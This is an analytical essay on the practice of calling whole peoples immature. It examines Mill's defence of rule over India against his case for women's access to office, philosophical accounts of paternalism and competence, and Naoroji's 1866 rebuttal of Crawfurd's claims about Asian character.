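# Attributing immaturity to whole peoples rather than to individuals

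## What it means to call a people immature

Rulers have often defended governing another people by calling that people immature, meaning unfit for now to run its own affairs, as a child is unfit to run a household. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave a famous statement of this idea in *On Liberty* (1859; reprinted in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XVIII*, 1977). He argued that nobody may force an adult to do something merely for that adult's own good. He made an exception for children, since they still need others to take care of them, and "for the same reason" he excluded societies he considered backward, in which "the race itself may be considered as in its nonage."

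*Nonage* is a legal word for the time before a person comes of age, a synonym of *minority* and *infancy*. According to Merriam-Webster, it can also mean a lack of maturity. Mill seems to use the word in both senses. But the law sets a date on which each minor comes of age, while Mill gave a condition for a whole people to meet. Liberty applies once they can improve through "free and equal discussion". Until then, a despot may rule them for their improvement, because, he thought, early progress is so hard that there may be no other way to achieve it. He did not say in that passage who should judge when a people meets the condition, or what a ruler owes to the members who meet it before their neighbours do.

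### Paternalism and competence

Paternalism means interfering with people, or deciding for them, on the ground that it is for their own good. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, Gerald Dworkin writes that X acts paternalistically towards Y if the act interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy, Y has not consented, and X acts only because X believes the act will promote Y's welfare or good. The third condition makes this definition hard to apply to empires, because a government that also wanted revenue or territory would fail it, and its rule would not count as paternalism however often its officials spoke of the people's good.

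The looser test in Kalle Grill's *Paternalism by and towards Groups* (2018) fits better. It considers an agent's motives, but also the reasons she believes justify her act and those she cites officially, "perhaps only rhetorically". An argument for ruling a people can then count as paternalistic whatever the ruler privately wanted. The argument still needs an answer, since a greedy governor might be right about who can govern.

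Competence is the ability to make a particular kind of decision well enough to be entitled to make it oneself. Doctors have worked out this idea in more detail than anyone, because they must decide whose refusal of treatment to obey. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* entry, they now assess a patient for one decision at one time. She may be able to choose one treatment but not another, or to choose only when a drug that makes her drowsy has worn off. The underlying abilities come in degrees, but the verdict is yes or no because someone must have the final say. A doctor who overrates a patient's competence fails to protect her, and one who underrates it takes away her power to direct her own life.

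Philosophers distinguish soft paternalism, which interferes with people who cannot choose competently, from hard paternalism, which interferes with people who can. Dworkin illustrates the difference with Mill's example of a man who is about to walk across a damaged bridge. Nobody can warn him because he speaks only Japanese. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him even then. Grill reports that most philosophers find soft paternalism much less troubling, though he thinks one critic, Jason Hanna, has challenged that view convincingly.

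Dworkin attributes to Mill the view that the burden of proof falls on those who want to interfere with an adult of sound mind, but on those who oppose interference when the person is a child. Calling a whole people under age shifts this burden for all its adults by treating them as children. An official no longer has to show that a particular merchant cannot manage his affairs. Instead, the merchant has to show that he can, and he may not get a hearing.

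### Three claims about a people

"They are not ready" can mean several things, and speakers slide between them without notice.

Calling a people immature may mean that every member is unfit for some task or right. A universal claim of this kind can be true of a group such as babies. No baby can sign a lease, so a rule that excludes all babies from signing one misjudges none of them.

Calling a people immature may be a statistical claim that most of its members are unfit, or that the average member is. For example, most passengers on a flight could not land the plane. This is still true if one passenger is an off-duty pilot, but anyone who concludes from it that the pilot couldn't land the plane is mistaken, and in an emergency that mistake could be dangerous.

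Calling a people immature may instead be a claim about the society as a whole, that it cannot sustain some institution, whatever the abilities of its individual members. For example, the residents of a block of flats may each handle their own money well, but their association keeps collapsing because they do not trust each other with the dues.

Each claim needs different evidence. A single precocious baby would disprove the first. Testing the second requires a count. Testing the third requires looking at the association's history, and testing every resident's arithmetic would not help.

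The philosopher Peter French distinguishes two kinds of group, as Peter Jones reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* entry. A crowd at a bus stop is an aggregate, and any responsibility or right ascribed to it consists entirely of those of the people standing there. A university faculty or an army is a conglomerate, with its own offices and procedures, and what is true of it need not be true of any of its members. Universal and statistical claims treat a people as an aggregate, while the collective claim treats it more like a conglomerate. The collective claim is harder to make about a people than about an army because, as Jones notes, social groups shift, have blurred edges, sit inside larger groups and contain smaller ones. A country may fail to hold an honest election while one of its provinces holds them regularly, so the verdict depends on where the speaker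 draws the boundary.

### The group-heterogeneity objection

The objection that every people contains competent adults runs as follows.

1. Deciding for an adult for her own good, without her consent, is justified only if she is not competent to make that kind of decision herself.
2. Any people contains some adults who are competent to make the decisions in question.
3. A ruler who treats the whole people as incompetent decides for those adults too.
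4. So the ruler's judgment is false of those adults, and the ruler's treatment of them is unjustified, whatever is true of the rest.

A hard paternalist will reject the first premise. Mill cannot reject it so easily, because it is close to his own principle about adults. But he bases that principle on utility and expressly gives up any appeal to abstract right, so he can ask whether exempting the competent few would do more good than harm. This is a serious reply, but it concedes that those few are competent.

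The second premise is factual, and whether it is true depends on the task and on where someone sets the bar. Few sizable populations lack people who can keep accounts or weigh evidence, but some may well lack anyone who can run a nuclear reactor. The bar itself should also be questioned. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on capacity, theorists in medicine reject any standard by which most ordinary adults would be incapable most of the time. Somebody who finds most adults of a country unfit could reasonably be asked whether his standard is wrong too. He might answer that governing is harder than consenting to surgery. That is true, but it is equally true in the ruler's own country.

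The third premise fails if the ruler exempts competent members, so the objection does not apply to a government that actually examines each person and exempts those who pass.

Against the universal claim the argument is decisive. One competent adult refutes it.

The statistical claim still stands as a statement of fact, but anyone who acts on it is now responsible for the people it is wrong about. If 95% of adults in a country of ten million adults could not do the thing in question, a rule that covered everyone would still be wrong about half a million people. Doctors once routinely inferred general incompetence from a diagnosis of mental illness. They no longer do, and a clinician must now assess whether the illness undermines the particular patient's grasp of the particular decision. The law of England and Wales takes the same approach. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person is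 presumed to have capacity, and nobody may conclude otherwise merely from the person's age, appearance or unwise choice, or from a condition that might lead others to unjustified assumptions. The test is whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision, after others have taken all practicable steps to help.

A defender of the statistical claim can reply that nobody could examine ten million people one by one. A blanket rule, which treats all members of a group alike without examining any of them, sometimes takes fewer resources than an individual test, which examines each person and exempts those who pass. Most people accept that trade-off for age limits. But saving resources does not make the judgment true of the half million.

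Pointing to competent individuals does not by itself refute the collective claim that a society cannot sustain an institution such as a parliament. The manager of a block of flats can agree that every resident is good with money and still predict that the residents' association will fail by May. Institutions need capable people to staff them, so a large supply of such people is evidence that an institution could work, but it is weak evidence. The collective claim also proves less than rulers have usually wanted it to. Even if a society cannot sustain a parliament, it does not follow that a foreign governor would do better or has any right to try, and the claim gives him no reason to keep a capable engineer out of the public works department.

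### Indivisible decisions

Doctors can handle medical consent one patient at a time. If one patient on a ward can decide about her operation and the man in the next bed cannot, the doctors follow her decision and look for a surrogate for him, and neither arrangement affects the other. But a people must decide on a constitution once for everyone, so its competent members cannot decide separately.

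Self-government, the rule of a people by institutions answerable to that people, consists largely of such decisions. Mill noted that the word is misleading, because it describes the government "of each by all the rest". Jones imagines that one person in a nation alone had a right that the nation be self-determining. His compatriots would then live in a self-determining nation because he was entitled to it, and he would have a right over their lives that they lacked. A similar problem arises when a competent citizen claims self-government as an individual, since control over only her private life would not be self-government, and control over the state would make her other people's ruler.

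What a foreign government takes from the competent citizen depends on who holds the right of self-determination. On one view that Jones describes, the right belongs to the people as a single entity, and she is wronged only as a part of it. On the other, which he traces to the philosopher Joseph Raz, the members hold the right jointly, because their shared interest is weighty enough to put others under a duty, although no one member's interest would be. In Jones's example, the safety of all the pedestrians in a city with dangerous traffic might oblige the authorities to build a network of walkways, though one pedestrian's safety could hardly do so. Raz's view gives the competent citizen a complaint of her own, for her share in the joint right, and this seems closer to how people under foreign rule have reason to see the wrong.

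Philosophers also disagree about whether collective incompetence would cancel the right. Some hold that only beings capable of choice can have rights. One of them, Adina Preda, concludes that a group has no rights unless it has procedures for deciding things together. This seems to imply that a conqueror could end a people's rights by dissolving its assemblies, which is hard to believe. Others base rights on interests, and on their view a people, like a child, may have a right it cannot yet exercise.

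Indivisibility excuses less than it first appears to, because rulers could give individuals much of what they withhold from a people, such as posts, licences and permission to publish. But somebody has to make the indivisible decisions, and if most people really were unfit to make them, the group-heterogeneity objection alone would support rule by the competent few about as well as it supports self-government. It is an objection to treating those few as children, so justifying votes for everybody takes another argument, about equality or about who looks after whose interests.

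### One act, many people affected

Philosophers usually define paternalism as something one agent does to one other person. Grill asks how this definition applies when an act affects many people at once. He considers three components of paternalism (interference, benevolence, and the objection of the person interfered with) and finds that each can be present for some of those affected and absent for others.

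Grill argues that paternalism is a property of interferences with particular people, so the same act can be paternalistic towards some of those it affects and not towards others. If someone removes the sleeping pills from a shared home to protect a suicidal housemate, they also interfere with another housemate who merely sleeps badly. She gets no benefit, and Grill calls the interference with her "a sort of collateral damage". A speed limit may protect pedestrians who never drive, but it does not interfere with them. Product-safety law interferes with everyone who buys a chainsaw, but most buyers are glad of it, so the state acts paternalistically only towards the few who object.

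He adds competence as a further difference, which bears directly on the group-heterogeneity objection. If only some of the people interfered with can choose competently, the same act is hard paternalism towards them and soft paternalism towards the rest. A decree that places a whole population under guardianship would be soft paternalism towards a resident who cannot manage the decisions in question and resents the help, but hard paternalism towards a competent lawyer who benefits from it against her will. If it doesn't benefit her, it is not paternalism towards her at all, and the ruler cannot defend it as being for her own good.

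Several well-known writers, including Dworkin, have preferred to judge the act as a whole. On what Grill calls the willing majority view, a measure such as putting fluoride in drinking water is not paternalistic if most of those affected consent and the government adopts it for the majority's sake, though it may be unfair to the rest. Grill thinks the cut-off at half is arbitrary. He also points out that a majority might consent for the minority's supposed good, and so paternalize the minority by consenting. Foreign rulers seldom asked for a majority's consent, so few of them could have appealed to this view, but a domestic elite with popular backing could.

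Grill defines a group as any collection of more than one person and declines to discuss groups as agents or victims in their own right. His method can therefore sort the individuals whom a statistical claim lumps together, but it does not address claims about the group as a whole. He also expressly sets aside prejudice against communities, classes and nations, though he grants that it can lead to their being treated paternalistically. This is a large omission for whole peoples, because his sorting starts from a finding about who is competent. A prejudiced ruler will already have got that finding wrong, either by setting a standard to fit his own countrymen or by never assessing the people who would meet it.

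## Mill on ruling India and on excluding women

Mill worked for roughly half his life at the East India Company, the trading company through which Britain governed much of India until 1858. Three years after leaving, he defended despotic rule over India in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861; reprinted in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XIX*, 1977). He wrote *The Subjection of Women* the same year. According to Stefan Collini's introduction to *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI* (1984), Mill delayed publishing it until 1869, when the campaign for women's votes had made readers more receptive.

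In *The Subjection of Women*, Mill argued that the law may not shut women out of public office if even a few are fit for it. This is close to the group-heterogeneity objection, yet at the same time he treated the whole of India as unfit to govern itself. Whether the two positions are consistent depends on exactly what he thought Indians could not do.

### The power to cooperate

In *Civilization* (1836), Mill had explained what he thought backward peoples lacked. He uses the word in a narrow sense, as the opposite of barbarism, and defines it by social arrangements. A civilised people farms, trades, lives in towns and villages, acts together in large groups, and has laws that protect people well enough for most of them to stop relying on their own strength. One person cannot have any of this alone, so whether someone lives a civilised life in Mill's sense depends on their society rather than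 on how intelligent they are.

Mill thinks the most accurate test of a people's progress is its power to cooperate. He grants "the savage" strength, courage, enterprise and often intelligence. But he thinks savage communities stay poor and weak because their members cannot cooperate, which requires giving up some of one's own will for a common purpose. His evidence is largely military. The Spanish fought Napoleon with enthusiasm, but none of their leaders would cooperate with another. He also cites the English conquest of the Indian states one by one.

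Failing to combine is weak evidence of incapacity. Rulers often fail to combine because they are rivals, and several of Napoleon's more "civilised" opponents also made separate peaces with him. But the form of the argument is important, because placing the defect in how people act together lets Mill admit that any number of individuals are intelligent without abandoning his claim about the people as a whole.

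Mill also thinks that a people learns to cooperate only by practice, starting with small things such as working a ship, drilling in an army or running a workshop with many workers. In general, he says, people learn to do a thing by doing something similar under easier circumstances. This view is sensible, but it is awkward for a defender of despotism, because subjects who take no part in government get no practice at governing.

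### When a parliament would fail

In the fourth chapter of *Considerations*, Mill sets three conditions for representative government. The people must be willing to accept it, willing and able to do what is necessary to preserve it, and willing and able to carry out the duties it gives them.

Mill argued that an assembly can restrain the ministers who control the machinery of government only if enough of the public would take its side. If people do not value the assembly enough to fight for it, the first party leader who can muster some force will overthrow it. If "only some small fraction" of them cares about national affairs, electors will use their votes for private or local ends. The men they elect will go into politics to make their fortunes, and a strong government will buy them off with a share of the spoils. Mill thought the kingdom of Greece was more or less in this condition, though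 he allowed that even its assembly of office-seekers helped to keep the press free.

Mill has already allowed here for a public-spirited minority, and he predicts failure anyway.

His best case concerns what he calls the spirit of locality. The inhabitants of an "Asiatic village", he writes, may have achieved "a tolerably effective popular government" of their own affairs, yet feel little sympathy with anyone beyond the village and have no practice in handling interests that many villages share. He knew of no such communities that had come to feel they were one people until a central authority had subdued them all.

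This is the strongest form of the collective claim. The villagers are competent, and examining them individually would reveal nothing wrong, because the problem is the lack of connection between villages.

Elsewhere in the chapter, though, Mill comes closer to making statistical claims about how most people in a country think and behave. He writes of very passive peoples who would elect their own tyrants, and says an assembly would faithfully reflect a people's ignorance, prejudice and "positive defects of national character".

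Mill is also gentler with Europeans. He says the French have something of a passion for governing others and too little desire to be left alone. In his account, this is why a parliament elected by a limited class broke down in corruption, and why votes for all men ended in one man having the power to deport people without trial. Yet he classes this failing among those that reduce the benefit of representative government without making a people unfit for it, and he does not conclude that a foreign power should govern France. India had never had a parliament of this kind that could fail, so it is hard to see what record could have earned Indians the same leniency.

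### From a failed parliament to a foreign governor

Mill saw that he needed a further argument for foreign rule over a people who could not sustain a parliament. He argues that native rulers usually share their people's weaknesses, and that exceptions such as Charlemagne and Peter the Great, who can greatly advance their countries, appear only by chance. A more civilised nation, he thinks, ought to be able to supply good despots constantly, backed by irresistible force and able to draw on the experience of advanced countries. He considers such rule legitimate if it does the most to help the subject people towards a higher stage of improvement, and he calls rulers who do not even aim at this "selfish usurpers".

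Mill then spends much of the eighteenth chapter explaining why foreign rulers will probably govern badly. They do not feel with the people. They depend on natives for information and do not know whom to trust, so they tend to trust the servile. English settlers think the people of the country "mere dirt under their feet", and they have friends and newspapers in England who take up their complaints. The British public knows almost nothing about India, and when it does interfere, it nearly always does so in the wrong place. Even its charity is misdirected, because the Indians with access to English sympathy are more likely to be dispossessed landlords than the peasants those landlords exploited.

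Mill's remedy was a permanent body of trained officials who had no duties except to the governed, which is how he saw the East India Company. He feared that abolishing it would harm both Britain and India. He was defending his former employer, and several of the difficulties he lists apply equally to the Company's officials, who were also foreigners. He admits that truly good government is not possible in these conditions and that the choice is between imperfect options.

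Mill admits that English officials must learn slowly, and never completely, what "a native of the country, of average practical ability" knows almost by instinct. This weakens his case more than he seems to notice, because it makes Indians of more than average ability look like the obvious recruits for the higher posts. He instead describes a service of men sent out from Britain in their youth, who start at the bottom and rise as they prove themselves. He says it is in no way unjust for officers selected and trained this way to be "exclusively eligible" for offices that require knowledge of India.

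### What it would take to exclude women

In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), Mill argues that to justify closing offices and professions to women, one would have to show that "no women at all are fit" for the highest work, and that the most eminent woman is inferior to the most mediocre man now doing it. He says it would not be enough to show that women are less gifted than men on average, or that fewer of them are fit for such work, even if that were true.

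His reason concerns how people get jobs. If competition or some other sensible method decides who fills a post, unfit women will not get it, and at worst fewer women than men will hold such posts. If the method is bad, it already lets in unfit men, and it does no additional harm if some of the unfit are women. A ban on women therefore doesn't protect the public in either case, but it reliably keeps out competent women.

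Mill's argument against excluding women implies that a blanket rule is useless as well as unfair wherever an individual test is already in place. This is a stronger objection than pointing out that the group has some competent members. Mill adds that the rule also harms everyone who might have hired the women or voted for them.

Mill also argues that what women have done proves they can do it, so Elizabeth I's reign settles whether a woman can govern. Their absence from an occupation proves very little, because society has trained them away from it. The lack of a female Beethoven therefore doesn't show that there could never be one. Mill calls it presumption to say what women are by nature when they have always lived in such an unnatural state.

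Mill treats the right to vote separately from the right to hold office. He says that choosing one's rulers is "a means of self-protection due to everyone", including people who will never be fit for office. In his view, the law may set conditions for voters, but they must be the same for both sexes. He remarks in passing that power now "holds a smoother language" and always claims to oppress people for their own good. He was thinking of the men who exclude women, but the description would fit colonial governors at least as well.

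### Offices and constitutions

On the question of a parliament, Mill's positions on women and India are compatible. A woman who wins a post or casts a vote joins an institution that already works, so nobody has to ask whether women could sustain a parliament by themselves. The decision to found a parliament for India could not have been made person by person, and even a thousand excellent candidates would not have shown that the electorate would defend it. Mill can therefore say that a few capable people are enough to make a ban on office unjust but not enough to sustain a constitution.

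Mill's argument about self-protection is harder to confine to women. If everyone is due a say in choosing their rulers, so are Indians, who on his own account badly needed protection from English settlers. He also calls responsibility to the governed the greatest of all securities for good government. Probably his best reply is that a vote protects people only where an assembly can restrain ministers, and that a people who would elect their oppressors would end up worse off. But this is a prediction, and he would need to support it for India. It gives no reason to withhold elections in villages, where he thought popular government could work. It also doesn't rule out an advisory assembly, which he had recommended in his fourth chapter for peoples divided by locality. He thought the best arrangement for them was a central ruler assisted by a body of local representatives, because it would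 educate the people and keep alive a tradition of government by consent, but his plan for India includes no such body.

Mill's two positions conflict over public offices. The government could appoint an individual Indian to a post in the revenue department without anyone first establishing a constitution, and could dismiss him if he did the job badly. Mill praised competitive examination as the way to choose India's civil servants. By his own reasoning about women, the examination makes it pointless to exclude Indians, since unfit candidates would fail it.

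Mill had even made the argument on behalf of colonists. He wrote that the government should open every office in the empire to the inhabitants of colonies such as Canada, as it already did to the people of Jersey and Guernsey. Few of them would benefit, he acknowledged, but when one person is denied an advantage because of a circumstance he shares with others, they feel it as "an affront to all". Mill then limited this to dependencies advanced enough for representative government. He gave no reason why people elsewhere would mind the affront less.

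In his evidence to Parliament in 1852, Mill favoured appointing Indians to high office as they became qualified for it. An Act of 1833 had already provided that no native of India should be barred from office because of his colour, descent or religion. In Hansard's *Government of India Adjourned Debate*, a member of Parliament recalls how warmly the historian and politician Thomas Macaulay had praised this clause, and complains that the Company's practice had not lived up to it. So by 1861 Mill had the principle, the statute and a method of selection that could have put them into effect, but he did not connect them in his chapter on India, as Indian critics soon would.

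A defender might justify the exclusion on grounds of the ruler's security, since a conquering government may not be able to be sure of the loyalty of officials drawn from the conquered. That reason has nothing to do with the Indian candidate's competence, and a government that acted on it could not claim to be excluding him for his own good.

Mill also treats evidence about women differently from evidence about subject peoples. He refuses to count women's lack of achievement against them because others have held them back. Yet he counts it against Indian states that they never allied against the English, and against subject peoples generally that they are passive. He had himself explained in the third chapter of *Considerations* that even well-meaning despotism makes people passive, because people make little effort when it is certain to be useless. A defender can fairly answer that the cause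 of an incapacity does not affect whether a parliament would survive next year. But the cause does affect the choice of remedy. Mill thought that serving on juries and in parish offices had made lower-middle-class Englishmen very different from those who had only ever kept accounts or served in shops. By that reasoning, a passive people should be given public duties early.

### Testing voters at home

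In England, Mill wanted to test voters individually. In the eighth chapter of *Considerations*, he proposed denying the vote to anyone who could not read, write and do basic arithmetic. Applicants would copy out a sentence and work a sum in front of the registrar. Mill thought that society owed everyone the schooling needed to pass, and that applying the test without providing that schooling was unjust. He would also have excluded people who paid no taxes or lived on parish relief, so ability was not his only criterion.

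Among those who qualified to vote, Mill proposed giving extra votes to people with more knowledge and judgment. He suggested judging this largely by occupation, so that a foreman would rank above a labourer, and a banker or a lawyer higher still. Occupation is a rough guide, since a foolish banker would start with more votes than a well-read weaver, so he also wanted voluntary examinations that would let the weaver qualify for the same extra votes. He insisted that the educated should never have enough votes to outweigh everyone else.

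These proposals bear on a disagreement about where Mill drew the line between the civilised and the rest. Alan Ryan wrote in 1974 that modern readers may flinch at Mill's defence of despotism, but should recognise that he was distinguishing the most ignorant Englishmen from the best-educated subject of Akbar, the sixteenth-century Mughal emperor. On this reading, Mill drew the line between whole societies, with every Englishman on the civilised side.

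Mill's remarks about his countrymen do not fit this very well. In 1829 he wrote to his French friend Gustave d'Eichthal that millions of people in Britain were still in the "same brutal ignorance and obstinate prejudice" as half a century before. He called them "the rear-guard of civilization" and said they would change only if somebody changed their "masters & guides". Two years later he wrote of the "most highly civilized portion of the people", which implies that other portions were less civilized. He was in his early twenties then, but his voting proposals of 1861 suggest that he had not entirely stopped believing these things. Inder Marwah argues in *Liberalism, Diversity and Domination* (2019) that Mill judged a people's readiness by how far they had learned to care about public affairs, and thought that the poor in civilised countries and the peoples he called uncivilised fell short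 in similar ways.

If Mill did regard many English workers as half-civilised, that supports the collective reading of his remarks on India. England still had a parliament that worked, so he cannot have believed that a working parliament requires a uniformly competent population. He instead credited the English with a settled dislike of letting anyone exercise power over them without good authority.

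But it also makes the difference in treatment harder to defend. For England's mixed population, Mill proposed sorting individuals, with a vote for those who passed and extra weight for those who knew more. He proposed no sorting for India. He comes closest to giving a reason in his fourth chapter, where he discusses countries in which a small group is far more civilised than everybody else. He says an assembly of the masses would waste what the small group has to offer and an assembly of the small group would keep the masses down, so he prefers a nearly absolute ruler who stands above both. His fear that a capable minority would govern for its own benefit is reasonable, but it also applies to English lawyers with extra votes, and there he thought limiting the number of those votes would be enough.

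### The quarrel among Mill's readers

Of Mill's critics, Uday Singh Mehta comes closest to the group-heterogeneity objection in *Liberalism and Empire* (1999). Chiu and Taylor report in *The Self-Extinguishing Despot* (2011) that he complains Mill lets "collective histories" decide what rights people have, and so loses sight of individual colonial subjects. This complaint seems correct about who could hold office in India, but it is incomplete about the constitution, because whether a parliament would survive does depend on collective facts.

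Mehta and Bhikhu Parekh, another critic, also accuse Mill of trying to impose a European way of life on people who already had their own. Tunick (2006), in *Tolerant Imperialism*, replies that by civilising Mill meant establishing the rule of law, security of property and habits of cooperation, and that none of this required Indians to become English. The eighteenth chapter partly supports him. Mill opposes teaching the Bible in India's government schools, even to pupils who ask for it, because Hindu parents would reasonably see it as an attempt to convert their children. Tunick also distinguishes the selfless empire that Mill defended from the one that existed, in which the Company's rice monopolies contributed to a famine that killed a third of Bengal's people in 1770. His defence answers the charge of intolerance fairly well, but it does little to justify denying a say to competent Indians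 who wanted one, since rulers who treat people as wards can respect their religion and still make all their decisions for them.

Beaumont and Li (2022), in *J. S. Mill's Anti-Imperialist Defence of Empire*, distinguish having an empire from acquiring one by aggression. On their reading, Mill allows a civilised state to rule a less civilised people in order to prepare them for liberal democracy, but forbids it to attack them for that purpose. Mill does say that conquest may benefit the conquered, which they take to mitigate the wrong but not justify it. If they are right, Mill would consider fewer empires legitimate, but the people ruled by a legitimate one would be no better able to show that they are mature.

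Jennifer Pitts, in *A Turn to Empire* (2005), objects that Mill drew only a crude contrast between barbarous and civilised societies, and that he avoided asking whether colonial rule was inherently prone to abuse. The second objection is hard to reconcile with what he wrote about the settlers, although he does treat abuse mainly as a problem for better officials to manage. Chiu and Taylor answer the first by reconstructing a sequence of stages from his writings. A people first learns obedience and steady work. The despot then replaces rule by his own will with rule by law, which leaves people to run more of their own lives. Chiu and Taylor suggest peasant farming at a fixed rent as an example, since a farmer who keeps whatever he grows beyond the rent has reason to plan and save. (In India, they note, the state and its local agents kept raising the rent.) After that, the despot encourages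 his subjects to resist local tyrants and builds the institutions through which they will one day govern themselves. His rule is legitimate only while he is preparing them for self-government.

Chiu and Taylor also deny that Mill contradicts himself about women. He permits despotism only if it aims at improvement, suits that aim, and falls on people whom persuasion cannot improve, and he thought that women could be persuaded. This explains why he exempted women as a class from despotism, but not why he would not exempt the particular Indians who could also be persuaded. Any Indian who could read *On Liberty* and argue with it was capable of improvement by discussion, which was Mill's own criterion for being of age.

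They are more critical of his account of motives. A despot has little reason to work patiently towards ending his own rule, and they find that Mill's answer relies on the cunning of history and on faith in disinterested experts. Mill also set no test for India and let the ruling country decide when its subjects were ready for self-government. An English labourer who wanted the vote would have known that he had to copy a sentence and do a sum, and he could have gone back to the registrar and tried again.

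## Naoroji's answer to Crawfurd in 1866

Mill thought that a backward people could grow up. John Crawfurd, a Scottish doctor and colonial administrator, was more pessimistic. In February 1866 he read a paper to the Ethnological Society of London, which studied human races. In it he argued that Asians were inferior to Europeans in mind and morals. Six weeks later Dadabhai Naoroji (1825–1917) answered him before the same society. Naoroji had taught mathematics in Bombay before becoming a cotton merchant in England, and he later sat in the House of Commons.

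Crawfurd knew parts of Asia well. According to Wong's *Colonial Discourse in Perspective* (2018), he served five years with the army in India, studied Malay in Penang, held senior posts in Java and governed Singapore from 1823 to 1826. He believed that human races had separate origins. Wong defends him as a scholar who wanted to get his facts right, and takes the Society's decision to hear and print Naoroji's criticism as a sign that its members wanted to test Crawfurd's hypothesis. That decision speaks well of the Society, but Crawfurd's evidence could still be bad, and Naoroji's reply mostly addresses that evidence.

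### Falling behind at eighteen

According to Naoroji, Crawfurd claimed that Indian students fell far behind Europeans at eighteen and never caught up. This is close to taking the metaphor of a people as a minor literally, except that Mill thought such a people could come of age.

Naoroji's reply, as printed in his *Essays, Speeches, Addresses, & Writings* (1887), begins with figures from the newspaper *The Friend of India*. More than 1,200 candidates had recently sought entrance to Calcutta University, 447 people had sat its first examination, and 120 had applied to compete for the B.A. Naoroji adds that ten years of teaching and ten more of observation had shown him the opposite of what Crawfurd described.

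The figures refute the claim that Indians cannot study past school age, since 120 of them were about to try for a degree. They are little evidence about Indians on average, because Naoroji gives no English figures for comparison and, by his own count, India had two hundred million people.

Naoroji's explanation of how the mistake arose is more useful. When English schools first opened in India, parents mainly sent boys there to learn enough English for a job in a government office, and most boys left once they had learned it. Many had also married young and were fathers before they were twenty, so they had to earn a living. Englishmen who did not know these reasons saw promising pupils stop learning, compared them with young men who could afford to go on studying, and concluded that Indians could make no progress after eighteen.

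Early marriage did not stop everybody; Naoroji himself had married at eleven. But his explanation implies, as Crawfurd's does not, that the gap will shrink as schools improve and more careers open to graduates. Naoroji thought this was already happening. He said education had advanced so much that some of the evidence Parliament had collected in the 1850s was out of date, although that evidence favoured Indians.

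Crawfurd had also claimed that Asia had few great names and great books. Naoroji answers with a list that runs from Confucius and Zoroaster to the Sanskrit grammarian Panini, and this is where he mainly relies on exceptional people. He also corrects Crawfurd's claim that no orientalist had ever ventured to translate the *Shahnameh*, the Persian national epic, because it had so little merit. Naoroji had asked the scholar Julius Mohl, who replied that four volumes of his own text and translation were already in print.

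### Judging a nation by its courts

Crawfurd's charge of dishonesty was broader. He wrote that among the more civilised Asians, lack of integrity "pervades all classes", though he made exceptions. He considered the Parsis, the small Zoroastrian community to which Naoroji belonged, truthful, and he admitted that Indian merchants kept their word in business. He also thought better of peoples he considered less civilised, such as the Burmese and Malays. The printed reply adds in parentheses that these seem to be the only ones he knows. The remark is witty but not quite fair, since Crawfurd had spent five years in India.

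Naoroji traces the bad reputation of Indians largely to the law courts. He cites a Colonel Sims, who had said that people judged Indians by those they met around the courts, where there were many temptations to lie. Some men made a living by selling evidence, Naoroji writes, and each successful perjury encouraged another. He adds that judges often knew too little of the local language to catch false witnesses, and that badly paid court staff took bribes.

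An Englishman who formed his opinion of Indians in a courtroom therefore had a sample that was small and skewed towards the fault he was looking for. Naoroji proposes punishing perjurers severely, which would put the blame on the people who had lied, instead of "raising up the cry of untruthfulness against the whole nation".

Naoroji also cites evidence in Indians' favour. Traders made very large deals with no record except an entry in the seller's books. Sir Erskine Perry, a former chief justice of Bombay, had said that crime was generally less frequent on Bombay island than in any similar community in Europe. Some of this evidence is selective too. A merchant whom nobody trusts soon goes out of business, so merchants may be more honest than their neighbours, just as professional witnesses are less honest. He also draws heavily on administrators who liked India. He has better grounds for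 thinking that honesty varies with circumstances than for thinking that Indians are on average as honest as anyone else.

Naoroji cites ancient writers, including Greeks hostile to Persia, who reported that Persians prized telling the truth above almost everything. If modern Persians are truthful, he argues, Crawfurd is wrong about them. If they are not, their character has changed while their ancestry stayed the same, so a difference in character does not prove a difference of race.

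### The Parsee gentleman

Naoroji then introduces an unnamed "Parsee gentleman" who had lived in England for nearly eight years and grown tired of hearing Asians called dishonest. He had been collecting evidence about the English, and had noticed the untruths in newspaper advertisements, the swindles of company promoters, and workmen who took longer over a job when paid by the hour. He had read the police reports and knew about corruption at elections. He had watched Britain annex Indian states in spite of treaties and charge India for a war in Afghanistan. He concluded that the English worshipped only gold, and that if there were gold in human blood they would find a way to extract it, and good reasons for doing so.

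Naoroji does not endorse this verdict, but he says that if evidence like Crawfurd's settles the character of Indians, he cannot see why the Parsee gentleman has not proved his case as well. An English audience would see at once that the gentleman's method was flawed because he had noted every fraud and ignored the honest shopkeepers. They could then hardly accept the same method when an Englishman applied it to India.

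Patel (2013), in *Dadabhai Naoroji and the Evolution of the Demand for Swaraj*, places the reply among Naoroji's first uses of what the historian Christopher Bayly called "counter-preaching", answering insults to the East by pointing out the faults of the West. This description is accurate but incomplete, because Naoroji wanted his listeners to reject both the insult to the East and the one he gave in return.

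Naoroji had seen the same mistake made in Bombay. When he and his friends tried to open schools for girls there around 1850, their opponents argued that English society was not very moral, and that educated girls would exchange secret letters.

Soon afterwards Naoroji says that when an Indian does wrong, Europeans at once condemn it as innate, but they treat similar acts by Europeans as "only individual delinquencies, or capable of explanation". Somebody who reasons like this will always find confirmation, because he counts an Indian clerk's bribe-taking as evidence against Indians in general and an English clerk's as evidence only against that clerk.

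Naoroji adds that the Englishmen in India were mostly educated men, who judged every Indian by their own standard. They were comparing a selected group of Englishmen with the whole population of India. A fairer comparison would have included people who had stayed in Britain, such as the Welsh farmers Naoroji mentions, who had just refused to fill in a government return about their cattle because they suspected a tax.

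### What Naoroji conceded

Naoroji concedes that the modern Englishman is "superior to the modern Hindu" in physical and mental development, public spirit, literature, science and arts. He attributes this to England's colder climate, centuries of free institutions, better schools and material progress, and to India's centuries of foreign rule and oppression. He objects to comparing old Asian civilisation with modern Europe. He says that having an Armstrong gun, then a modern piece of artillery, does not show that a man is stronger than one who has no weapon.

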